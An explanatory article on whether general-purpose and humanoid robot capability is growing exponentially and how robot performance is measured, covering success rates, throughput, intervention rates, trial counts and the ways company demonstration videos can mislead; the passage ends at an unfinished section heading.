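# Is Robot Capability Growing Exponentially? How Physical Task Performance Is Measured

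## What would exponential growth in robot capability mean?

Robot capability means which physical tasks a robot can complete, how often it succeeds, how fast it works, and how well it handles unfamiliar objects and places. Factories have used robots for decades, but most of those robots repeat one task, such as welding the same joint or moving the same part, in a fixed place. Since about 2023, public attention has turned to general-purpose robots, especially humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people and which their makers want to sell for many kinds of work. These robots have visibly improved, and some company heads and journalists call the improvement exponential. Many people describe the progress of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same way.

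"Exponential" has an exact mathematical meaning and describes the growth of one quantity at a time. Judging whether robot capability is growing exponentially therefore starts with identifying what contributes to a robot's performance and which of those factors have been measured.

### What a robot's performance depends on

A robot's result on a task depends on its body, its sensors, its policy, the setting and the amount of human help. The policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(A | o), where the observation o contains camera images, an instruction in words and the current state of the robot's joints, and the output A is a "chunk", a short run of future movements. Chunks help because a large network runs only a few times a second,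 while the robot needs commands tens of times a second.

A robot's hardware limits what it can do, and a better policy cannot remove those limits. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes TWIST, a 2025 system from Stanford and Simon Fraser University in which a humanoid copies the posture of a human operator. Although a person did all the thinking, the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous work. Robots also lack a human's sense of touch. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, and the New York University roboticist Ludovic Righetti says in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that even dexterous robot hands cannot match that sensitivity. For some tasks, cameras can compensate. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who published a list of household challenges for robots, told Scientific American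 that he had expected inserting a key to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot policies, did it with vision alone.

A robot's score can depend heavily on the setting and the objects it handles. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, cites Physical Intelligence's success rates for folding laundry, which are 95% for t-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Roboticists interviewed for the report estimate that warehouse robots that pick up goods or unload boxes succeed more than 99% of the time, partly because the operator can arrange the warehouse around the machine. Human help can also go unnoticed. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests, and Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly steering them remotely.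 A higher score may therefore come from motors that run cooler or laundry that is easier to fold, as well as from a better control policy.

### How engineers train a policy

The most direct training method is imitation. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded situation is close to the person's command. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to train a robot to turn a sock inside out. Across the company's attempts at Holson's challenges, the robots succeeded about 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person.

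When a robot learns by imitation, its errors tend to compound. A small error puts the gripper in a position that no example covers, which makes the next command a little worse. Predicting movements in chunks reduces this problem, but it doesn't reduce the time people must spend producing examples. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yield just eight more hours of data.

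Reinforcement learning in simulation avoids that limit. The policy controls a virtual robot, tries movements and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as distance covered without a fall. Training makes the better-rewarded movements more likely. A computer can run a vast number of attempts in the time a real robot needs for one. The difficulty is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical machine. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, uses the term "blind gymnast" for a robot that performs its routine beautifully until it meets a kerb that the simulation lacked.

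Most recent policies for robot arms and hands begin with pretraining, in which engineers train one network on broad data from many tasks, and often many robots. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples of a particular job. The pretrained network is called a robot foundation model. The most prominent kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), starts from a network already trained on images and text from the internet and adds movements as an output. Kadam and Parsa report that Physical Intelligence's π0, released in October 2024, used about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA, released in January 2026, about 20,000. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes supervised learning on matched images, instructions and actions as the usual way to train a VLA, so these models still learn mainly by imitation.

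There is decent evidence that pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with single-task policies over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The pretrained model matched or beat the single-task policies on nearly every task, according to Rivière and Denain. Developers can also use reinforcement learning on physical robots after fine-tuning. One such method, RECAP, trains on the robot's own attempts together with human demonstrations and corrections. It roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its test tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

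### Moving the body and handling objects

Locomotion means moving the robot's own body, by walking, running or rolling. Manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects. Picking up a can of Coke is often harder for a robot than doing a backflip, though people tend to find the backflip more impressive. Roboticists use the term Moravec's paradox for the observation that what humans do without effort may be very difficult for a machine.

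Handling objects is harder for robots than moving around, partly because objects react to being touched. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each behave differently in a gripper, and a policy has to allow for all of them. Handling objects also takes more precision. Rivière and Denain write that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

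Simulation also suits locomotion better than manipulation, because the physics of a body moving on a floor is easier to reproduce than the physics of fingers handling cloth. Faster running is therefore poor evidence of progress in folding laundry, even if the same humanoid does both. Kadam and Parsa do list manipulation models pretrained on a large share of simulated data alongside real examples, including Nvidia's GR00T N1, which used 780,000 simulated trajectories. Goldberg's 2025 remark that "simulation doesn't seem to work" for dexterous tasks now looks a little too strong.

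### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, as in Q(t) = Q₀ + kt, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor, as in Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in one year and sixteenfold in two.

S-shaped growth begins like exponential growth and then levels off towards a ceiling K. The standard formula is the logistic curve, Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where r sets the pace and m is the time when Q reaches half of K. The curve is almost exactly exponential while Q is far below K, so early data can fit both shapes without showing where the ceiling is.

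A success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task, cannot exceed 100%. A rate that starts at 1% can double only six times, to 64%, before the next doubling would pass that limit. A claim of lasting exponential growth must therefore be about a quantity that can keep growing, such as robots built per year or hours of work between failures.

Here is an invented example. A company releases three models, each a year after the last, and tests them on the same shirts.

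| Model | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Failures per 100 attempts | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | n/a | 50 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 94.1% | 14.1 | 5.9 | 16 |

The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, or the average number of successes for each failure. The yearly gain in percentage points has halved, but the odds have quadrupled every year. Both calculations are correct. Somebody who pays per folded shirt cares mostly about the percentage, while somebody who wants to leave the robot alone all afternoon cares about the number of shirts between failures and may find the latest improvement the most valuable.

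If a success rate follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its odds grow exponentially, so the two descriptions are equivalent. The odds are e^(r(t−m)), where t is time, r is the growth rate and m is the time at which the success rate reaches 50%. Odds have no upper limit, but they stop growing if the success rate levels off below 100%. If 2% of the shirts are too large for the robot's arms, the success rate stops at 98% and the odds stop at 49.

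Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that "frontier capabilities double every 5 weeks". The company, which offers to evaluate developers' models and so has an interest in the subject, measures relative capability by the best policy's odds of beating π0. These odds stayed flat for most of two years and then climbed to 104 to 1 by November 2026. At those odds, the best policy wins about 99.0% of comparisons, and one more doubling would raise that to 99.5%. Progress also sped up on another of Playground's measures, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, but that share did not double nearly as quickly. It rose from 25% to 43% in three months, a factor of 1.7, while the odds grew more than ninefold.

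Short records are a further problem because curves of almost any shape can pass through two points. Using only models A and B from the table, a straight line projects 110% success a year later and a constant growth factor in the success rate projects 128%, both of which are impossible. A constant factor in the failure rate (50%, 20%, 8%) gives 92% success, a constant factor in the odds gives 94.1%, and an S-curve with its ceiling at 85% gives something under 85%. A third result would rule out some of these curves, but telling the rest apart would take several more results, with known dates and the same test each time.

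### Four different claims

"Robots are improving exponentially" can refer to the number of robots produced, hardware performance, what policies can do, or the useful work robots do. Each is measured in its own units, and any of them can grow while another does not.

Production is the easiest to count. Humanoid shipments rose 272% in a year, to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global in Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* (2026). A single year-on-year comparison is again only two data points, though. Hardware performance covers speed, strength, endurance and precision. People often discuss price alongside these, but a cheaper robot isn't necessarily more capable. Claims about policies concern success rates, speed and transfer, which is the ability to handle objects, places or tasks absent from the training data.

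Useful work is the hardest to establish. Another research firm, Counterpoint, puts more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 in entertainment, data collection or research. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of volume. The figures may differ because one firm counts a hired dancing robot as entertainment and the other counts it as commercial. Either way, shipment figures count machines sold, and a machine's useful work depends on how many hours it runs, which tasks it finishes and how much human supervision it needs.

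Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, combined several of these in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that humanoids would improve through "three things that are growing exponentially multiplied by each other": digital intelligence, AI chips and electromechanical dexterity. He also predicted that robots would then build more robots. If the three quantities each doubled every year, their product would double every four months. But dexterity has no standard unit that could double, and a factor that levels off stops adding to the growth of the product. Musk also told Patel that factory output "always follows an S-curve".

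### Why people compare robots with language models

Robot engineers have adopted much of the method used to train language models, pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and VLAs contain language models. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that a language model completes half the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* reported that this length doubles about every seven months. Because the training methods are similar, it is natural to expect robot capability to grow exponentially too. The Infobae editorial *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) argues that robotics is starting to benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. It adds that, by one indicator, the physical ability of language models connected to robots doubles every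 two months.

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2026, describes robotics progress as "only weakly coupled" to progress in the leading language models, because robotics labs mostly scale their own models on their own data. The link may be getting stronger, since general-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking by November.

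The newsletter Understanding Robots answered "I don't know" in October 2026 when asked how quickly robot capabilities are advancing. Language-model developers all work towards much the same skills, especially coding, so scores on different tests tend to rise together and evaluators can combine them into one figure. Robotics companies, however, often tune a robot for a particular task, and a good score on that task may be a poor guide to how the robot would perform even on a closely related one.

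## How should performance on a physical task be measured?

To test a robot policy, evaluators have to let it control a robot, real or simulated, and score what happens. Each scored attempt from a defined starting state is a trial. Evaluators can't rely on comparing the policy's movements with a recording of a person doing the task, the way they can compare a language model's answers with an answer key. The newsletter essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that a robot's small errors compound and that a good policy corrects for them. A policy that closely matches the recording may therefore fail the task, while one that moves quite differently succeeds.

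### Success rate and partial credit

The usual measure, the success rate, depends on what the evaluator accepts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a guide to testing robot policies, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated, and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three scored the attempt as a failure, and the third scored it as a success.

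The time limit on a trial also affects the measured success rate. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports that the Toyota Research Institute's policies turned a mug the right way up more often on real robots than in simulation. Simulated trials stopped after a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end the real ones. When the team applied the simulation's time limit to the real trials, the success rate on real robots was similarly low.

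Extra attempts can raise the score just as much. *HyperSim* (2026), which trains robots in simulation for use on real machines, reports success on the first attempt separately from success within three. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, a robot allowed three attempts succeeds about 94% of the time.

Evaluators who combine results from several tasks must also decide how to weight them. Suppose a robot succeeds in 81 of 90 trials on an easy task and in 1 of 10 on a hard one. Its success rate is 82% if every trial counts equally and 50% if both tasks count equally. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports an average across families of tasks alongside the pooled figure.

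Partial credit gives points for the steps a robot completes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies on picking up two spatulas, flipping a pancake and putting it on a plate. One policy succeeded in 4 of 23 trials (17%), but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards, so its developers know which step to fix.

A customer who wants breakfast may care less about the flipping. If picking up each of the two spatulas, the flip, the lift and the final result each count for a fifth of the score, this policy scores 68%. The best of the three policies, which finished the task 83% of the time, scores 93%. The score also depends on how finely the task is divided, so splitting "pick up the spatula" into reaching, gripping and lifting would raise the weaker policy's score without any change in its behaviour.

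### Speed and throughput

Speed relative to a person is the time a person needs divided by the time the robot needs. It distinguishes fast successes from slow ones, which the success rate counts equally. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded times of 4 and 15 seconds in two successful trials of pushing a bowl. In the slower trial, the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it.

Average completion times often leave out failed trials, as in *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection on real robots. A robot that succeeds only with the easiest shirts can then look fast. Throughput, the number of tasks completed per hour, avoids this because failed attempts take time without adding to the count. If p is the success rate and T is the average length of a trial in seconds, throughput is 3,600 × p / T. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on robots that move around and handle objects, includes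 time-outs, safety stops and resets in T.

A machine's throughput depends on its success rate as well as its pace. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory tasks, points out that a conveyor belt delivering a part every four seconds offers 900 opportunities an hour, not necessarily 900 good parts. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time produces 720 good parts an hour, as many as a flawless robot on a belt that delivers a part every five seconds.

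Throughput can keep improving after the success rate has levelled off, so measuring success rate alone can miss progress. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's paper on learning from a robot's own experience, success with t-shirts and shorts was close to its maximum after fine-tuning, but further training still raised throughput significantly.

Throughput doesn't measure the damage done by failures, though. A robot that succeeds 50 times an hour may have made 50 attempts or 100, and 50 failures an hour matter if it is handling fragile objects such as wine glasses. Speed per task can also understate a robot's daily output. Rivière and Denain note that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for some of its slowness. At 40% of human speed, it would do as much in 20 hours as a person does in eight.

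### Human help and time between failures

The intervention rate is how often a person must help, correct or reset the robot, per hour or per task. An hourly rate can make a slow robot look more independent than a fast one that needs help equally often per task. If two robots each need help with one shirt in 20, the one that attempts 20 shirts an hour needs help once an hour, while the one that attempts five needs help only once every four hours.

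Performance measurements should also account for remote help. According to Rivière and Denain, Loki Robotics says it has run its cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but also that many unusual cases required teleoperation. Long shifts are weak evidence of autonomy unless the company also reports how often people took over.

Mean time between failures is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. That implies about five bad folds, so the mean time between failures is about five hours if a bad fold counts as a failure. If only a stoppage counts, it is unknown, because the robot never needed rescuing during the run.

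Even a full day without a stoppage leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a robot stops. If stoppages occur at random at a constant rate, a robot that stops every eight hours on average has a 5% chance of getting through 24 hours without one.

### Unfamiliar objects and places

Evaluators measure transfer by comparing a robot's results in unfamiliar conditions with its results in familiar ones. New objects, new places and new tasks need separate tests, because a robot that folds familiar shirts in a new house may still fail to fold jeans.

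The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the number of new objects matters more than the number of trials when the claim is about unfamiliar objects. A hundred trials with one new shirt show how well a robot folds that shirt, but are little evidence of how well it folds shirts in general. If the test is to reliably fold five new shirts chosen at random from a shop, a robot that can handle only 55% of the shop's shirts would still pass about one time in twenty.

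Large training sets make it harder to tell what is new to a robot. The Toyota team chose objects that it believed were missing from its pretraining data, but much of that data came from other laboratories, so the team could not guarantee that the objects were new.

### Cost, and two robots that swap places

Cost per completed task combines several of these measures. If a robot costs R per hour to own and run, needs k interventions per hour at a cost of H each, and completes q tasks per hour, each completed task costs (R + kH) / q, plus the cost of any damage. The purchase price is a poor substitute. Rivière and Denain describe a $13,500 humanoid that poured water on leaves and the floor while watering plants. They also describe a box-unloading robot, estimated to cost $300,000 to $500,000, that appears to work faster than people.

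Here is an invented comparison of two laundry robots, each costing $5 an hour. The times include resets.

| Measure | Slow robot | Fast robot | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, familiar shirts | 98% | 85% | Slow |
| Time per attempt | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Fast |
| Folded shirts per hour | 9.8 | 25.5 | Fast |
| Interventions per hour | 0.1 | 2 | Slow |
| Success rate, unfamiliar clothes | 55% | 75% | Fast |
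| Cost per shirt, $2 per intervention | $0.53 | $0.35 | Fast |
| Cost per shirt, $10 per intervention | $0.61 | $0.98 | Slow |

A laundry with staff in the same room would probably choose the fast robot, but someone who leaves the house while the robot works would choose the slow one, at least if all the shirts are familiar. When help becomes more expensive, the robot that cost less becomes the one that costs more, though neither machine has changed.

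Real comparisons are harder because companies report results for different items. DYNA's 99.4% is for napkins, which its robot folded at about 60% of human speed. Physical Intelligence's 95% is for t-shirts and shorts, and Rivière and Denain estimate that its robots fold simple items at about a fifth of human speed. But the company's robots also fold jeans, and its π0.6 model has folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. We can't tell from these figures which company's robot is better at laundry.

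### How errors add up over many steps

A long task gives a robot many chances to fail. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the success rate per step. Raising that rate from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of completing a 20-step task, from about 36% to about 82%. Completing the task nine times out of ten requires about 99.5% per step. The same effect matters when robots are measured by the length of task they can complete.

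The formula is only a rough guide, because steps differ in difficulty and affect one another. For example, a crooked first fold makes the second one harder. In the pancake test, the weakest policy completed the early steps every time but lifted the pancake in only 5 of 23 trials, so almost all of its failures came at the lift.

Recovering from mistakes can greatly improve a robot's success rate. If the robot in the 95% example notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time. The robot then completes all twenty steps about 95% of the time instead of 36%. Retrying only works when the failure can be undone, so it helps a robot that drops a shirt but not one that breaks an egg.

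### How many trials are enough?

If a robot folds eight shirts in ten trials, its observed success rate is 80%. Its true rate, the share it would fold in a very long series of such trials, may be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

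If a robot succeeds in eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so it might fail about half the time or only rarely. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between about 71% and 87%.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses a simpler approximation. With ten trials, it gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way near a success rate of 50%, and 19 points near 90%. A 19-point margin around 90% extends above 100%, so the Wilson interval is preferable for small samples. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the same number for real robots, because the margin is then at most about ten points. Halving that margin would take about 400 trials.

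Many studies fall well short of this. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of robot manipulation are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials. Fifty trials generally leave an interval 20 to 30 points wide, according to the Toyota study's web page (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues).

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. An evaluator needs about 200 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. Detecting the difference between 90% and 95% with the same error rates takes more than 400 trials per policy. Measuring progress therefore takes more trials as robots become more reliable.

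To show that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 trials without a failure. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing that test. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 475 trials in total to support the same claim.

Running enough trials to compare two policies is easy in simulation but slow on hardware. Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, comparing a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 90% of the time would take nearly four days for a single task.

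### Stopping a comparison early

If evaluators run an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stop as soon as one policy looks significantly better, they get too many false alarms, because each additional check is another chance for a lucky streak to look like a real difference. Sequential tests account for repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one, called STEP, for trials scored only as success or failure.

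N-SCORE, a method from Snyder and colleagues, also accepts partial credit. It runs the new and old policies in pairs and keeps an evidence score X, which starts at 1. After each pair, it multiplies X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets before the pair's results are known. The evaluator stops and declares the new policy better once X reaches 20.

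If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, the reverse result halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss would therefore take X past 20, which is enough to conclude that the new policy is better, however many ties came in between.

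Snyder and colleagues applied these tests to Toyota's real-robot results on five long tasks. The original plan required 500 trials, whereas STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE with partial credit 286. For slicing an apple and clearing up litter, the tests reached a decision only with partial credit. No method reached a decision for fitting a bicycle brake rotor. Partial credit compares how far the policies get on average, rather than how often they finish.

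All of these tests assume that trials are independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, the scene is not reset between jobs, so a misplaced part can spoil several jobs in a row. A run of 100 jobs is therefore closer to one observation than to 100, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends using whole runs as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence between jobs.

### The Toyota study

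The Toyota team tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a robot better at a particular one. It trained "large behavior models", its name for robot foundation models, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned them for individual tasks. It compared them with policies of the same design trained from scratch on a single task. The robots were pairs of arms at a table. The team usually ran 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, for a total of 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials.

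On the real robots, the evaluator ran every policy from the same starting arrangement of objects before moving on to the next arrangement. The policies ran in random order to keep a change in lighting from favouring one of them. The evaluator was not told which policy was running, to keep their hopes from biasing the scores. To restore an arrangement, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched an overlaid image of the desired scene.

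Other staff then checked the scoring of about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds, and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success scores. That error is small for comparing policies, but too large for proving a failure rate below 1%.

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned models did better than the single-task policies. But on 16 simulated tasks that had also appeared in pretraining, they were measurably better on three, worse on one and indistinguishable on twelve. When the team changed the lighting, colours and camera positions, the fine-tuned models were better on ten and worse on one. Pretraining therefore seems to help most when conditions differ from those in the training data, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

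Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task, by a factor of three to five in the more demanding tests. In a test where real robots set a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons on real robots and indistinguishable from it in the other five. The team later found an error in how its software had scaled the training data, which may have worsened the model's performance.

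The study compares training methods, and its success rates do not show how capable robots are in general. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Comparing these rates with another laboratory's results from a later year would not show how fast robots are improving. The confidence intervals also account only for chance variation between trials. Training the same policy again on the same data might make the robot perform somewhat better or worse, and the team did not measure that variation.

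*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises the Toyota team for choosing 50 and 200 trials without deriving those numbers. The usual formula suggests that, when success rates are near 50%, 50 trials per policy can reliably detect only differences of almost 30 percentage points or more, and 200 trials can detect differences of about 14. The team acknowledges that it may have missed small effects. It also warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise", since many of its own findings appeared only with unusually large samples.

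### What a report must state

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the conditions of a test along with its result. To compare two robots, or one company's robots in different years, a reader needs at least the following:

- The success criterion, including the time limit and the number of attempts allowed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise that the person who designs the task should write the criterion before testing and that somebody else should score the trials, because a newcomer is more likely to notice an ambiguity.
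- The starting states, preferably with pictures. In one of their tests, two shirt-folding policies always succeeded from three of five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. After a reorganisation of the lab, a policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials failed in all eight repeats from the same arrangements.
- The number of trials for each task and condition, as well as the percentage. For pancake policies with 15 successes in 18 trials and 11 in 17, the researchers put the probability that the apparently weaker one is actually better at 11%. With ten times as many trials at the same rates, there would be almost no doubt.
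- The resets, meaning who or what put the objects back, how closely the scene matched the original, and whether the time counts towards throughput.
- All human help, including remote control, corrections and rescues, and how each affected the score. For filmed attempts, the report should also say how many others took place and how somebody selected the ones shown.
- What was new to the robot, with the number of unfamiliar objects, places and tasks, and how the evaluators checked that they were absent from the training data.

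## What do company demonstrations and factory pilots prove?

Most people know humanoid robots from videos published by the manufacturers. These videos seldom include a success rate or the number of trials, and even a genuine one can mislead viewers about what a robot can do. Some companies have also released uncut videos of runs lasting hours or days, or totals from months of factory work. These are much better evidence, although they often lack important figures too.

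### How a genuine video can mislead

The most serious omission in a demonstration is failing to disclose that a person is operating the robot. On 10 October 2024, at a film studio near Los Angeles, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Elon Musk told the audience that "Optimus is not a canned video" and that the robot would be able to babysit and mow lawns. Gizmodo noted that he gave no sign that the robots were not autonomous.

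*Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, reports that Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' conversations and games, according to people familiar with the matter. The robots walked without remote control. Musk had asked for them only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready. The event was still evidence about the hardware, because even under remote control a robot needs good enough arms and hands to pour a beer.

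A year later, another humanoid maker, 1X, launched its household robot Neo as "consumer-ready", but a person off to the side was steering it, according to *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, an AFP article published by the University of Georgia.

Once a company has kept quiet about a robot's human operator, outsiders find it hard to interpret later events. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like a person taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that the cause is unknown and that Tesla did not immediately respond to questions. Two months earlier, Musk had said, quite possibly correctly, that nobody was controlling an Optimus that performed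 kung fu at a film premiere.

Speeding up the footage can hide how slow a robot is. Physical Intelligence's robots took four to ten times as long as a person on most of Holson's household challenges, so a developer could make similar footage look human-paced by playing it four to ten times faster. Viewers can sometimes tell because falling objects drop too quickly. Labeling the footage with its playback speed removes the problem.

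Cuts in a demonstration video can hide resets, rescues and failed steps. Suppose a task has five steps and the robot completes each one half the time. Filming the whole task in one shot takes 32 attempts on average, since 0.5⁵ is 1/32. If the crew can cut between steps and resume from the end of the last successful step, it needs about two attempts per step, or ten single-step attempts in total.

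A tidy setting also makes a task easier. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes an announcement in which Figure, a humanoid maker, criticises "tightly staged environments" for missing the messiness of the real world. He points out that the homes in Figure's own videos are far tidier and emptier than ordinary people's homes. Understanding AI writes that a change in lighting could make many past demonstrations fail.

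Finally, the robot may have trained on the same objects that appear in the video. The Chinese company Galbot has to train its warehouse robot on each new product, though it says this takes only five minutes. Physical Intelligence's researchers went through a lot of oranges while training a robot to peel them. The video shows that the robot can peel an orange, but it is weak evidence that the robot could peel a grapefruit. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* points out that dishwashers pose the same problem, because every household owns different dishes and a robot has to learn about them.

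Generalist, an American developer of robot models, avoided part of this problem at an Nvidia conference in March 2026. Its two-armed robot put a phone into its box and took it out again, and the company said it had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the most impressive demonstration they saw there.

### Choosing the best take

A company can film many attempts and publish the one that worked, even if no one operates the robot, edits the footage or tidies the room. If each take succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n takes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

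| Robot's success rate | 1 take | 10 takes | 100 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a company's robot succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and that rate stays the same for two years. In the first year the company films ten attempts, probably records no successes and publishes nothing. In the second it films a hundred, almost certainly records at least one success and publishes it. The public sees what looks like a new skill, although the robot hasn't improved.

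The strength of a successful video as evidence depends on how the company chose it. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot's success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 90%. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of the 90% rate. If the company instead films a hundred attempts and shows the best, the odds stay almost exactly even, because a robot with either success rate would nearly always succeed at least once.

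The same effect appears when nobody selects takes on purpose. If 20 companies each film one attempt with a robot that succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and people will share the video of that success.

### What one success proves

Brooks has long argued that people misjudge robots by judging them as they would a person. Someone who watches a stranger pour a beer can safely assume that the stranger could also pour water, wipe up a spill and pick up a glass from the floor, because these skills nearly always go together in people. A robot's developers may have trained it only to pour beer, so one good performance is poor evidence of general competence. Brooks writes that human-like robot hands in videos of a single task "do not generalize at all well beyond that task".

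Brooks has a stake in the argument because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors have asked why it bothers when humanoids will soon take over. His claim may also be getting weaker. In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that it says can complete a new task after one human demonstration, and the startup Skild AI soon made a similar claim for its model S1, on tasks of up to ten minutes. If outsiders confirm those claims, a video of one task will become better evidence of how a robot would do on others. For now, a viewer learns more from knowing how much the robot was trained on the task before the video.

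A demonstration does prove that a task is possible, which is the usual reply to Brooks, and that can matter a lot. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins note that folding a shirt seemed almost impossible for a robot five years ago and is now mundane. Unimpressive footage can also be informative. In 2026 the company Humanoid showed robots very slowly putting olive oil in a bag. Gizmodo gave this qualified praise as "a real achievement", partly because nobody was steering the robots and partly because the company was confident enough to let a person stand next to them.

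But years can pass between a robot's first success at a task and useful work. By 1961, Heinrich Ernst had connected a robot arm to a computer at MIT and had it stack blocks. In 2024 Brooks wrote that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Self-driving cars have been slow too. In 2015 the head of Google's project said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. A decade later the project, now called Waymo, runs robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

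A dated list of first demonstrations can show when various tasks became possible for robots, but not how quickly robots became reliable at them.

### Figure's package sorting

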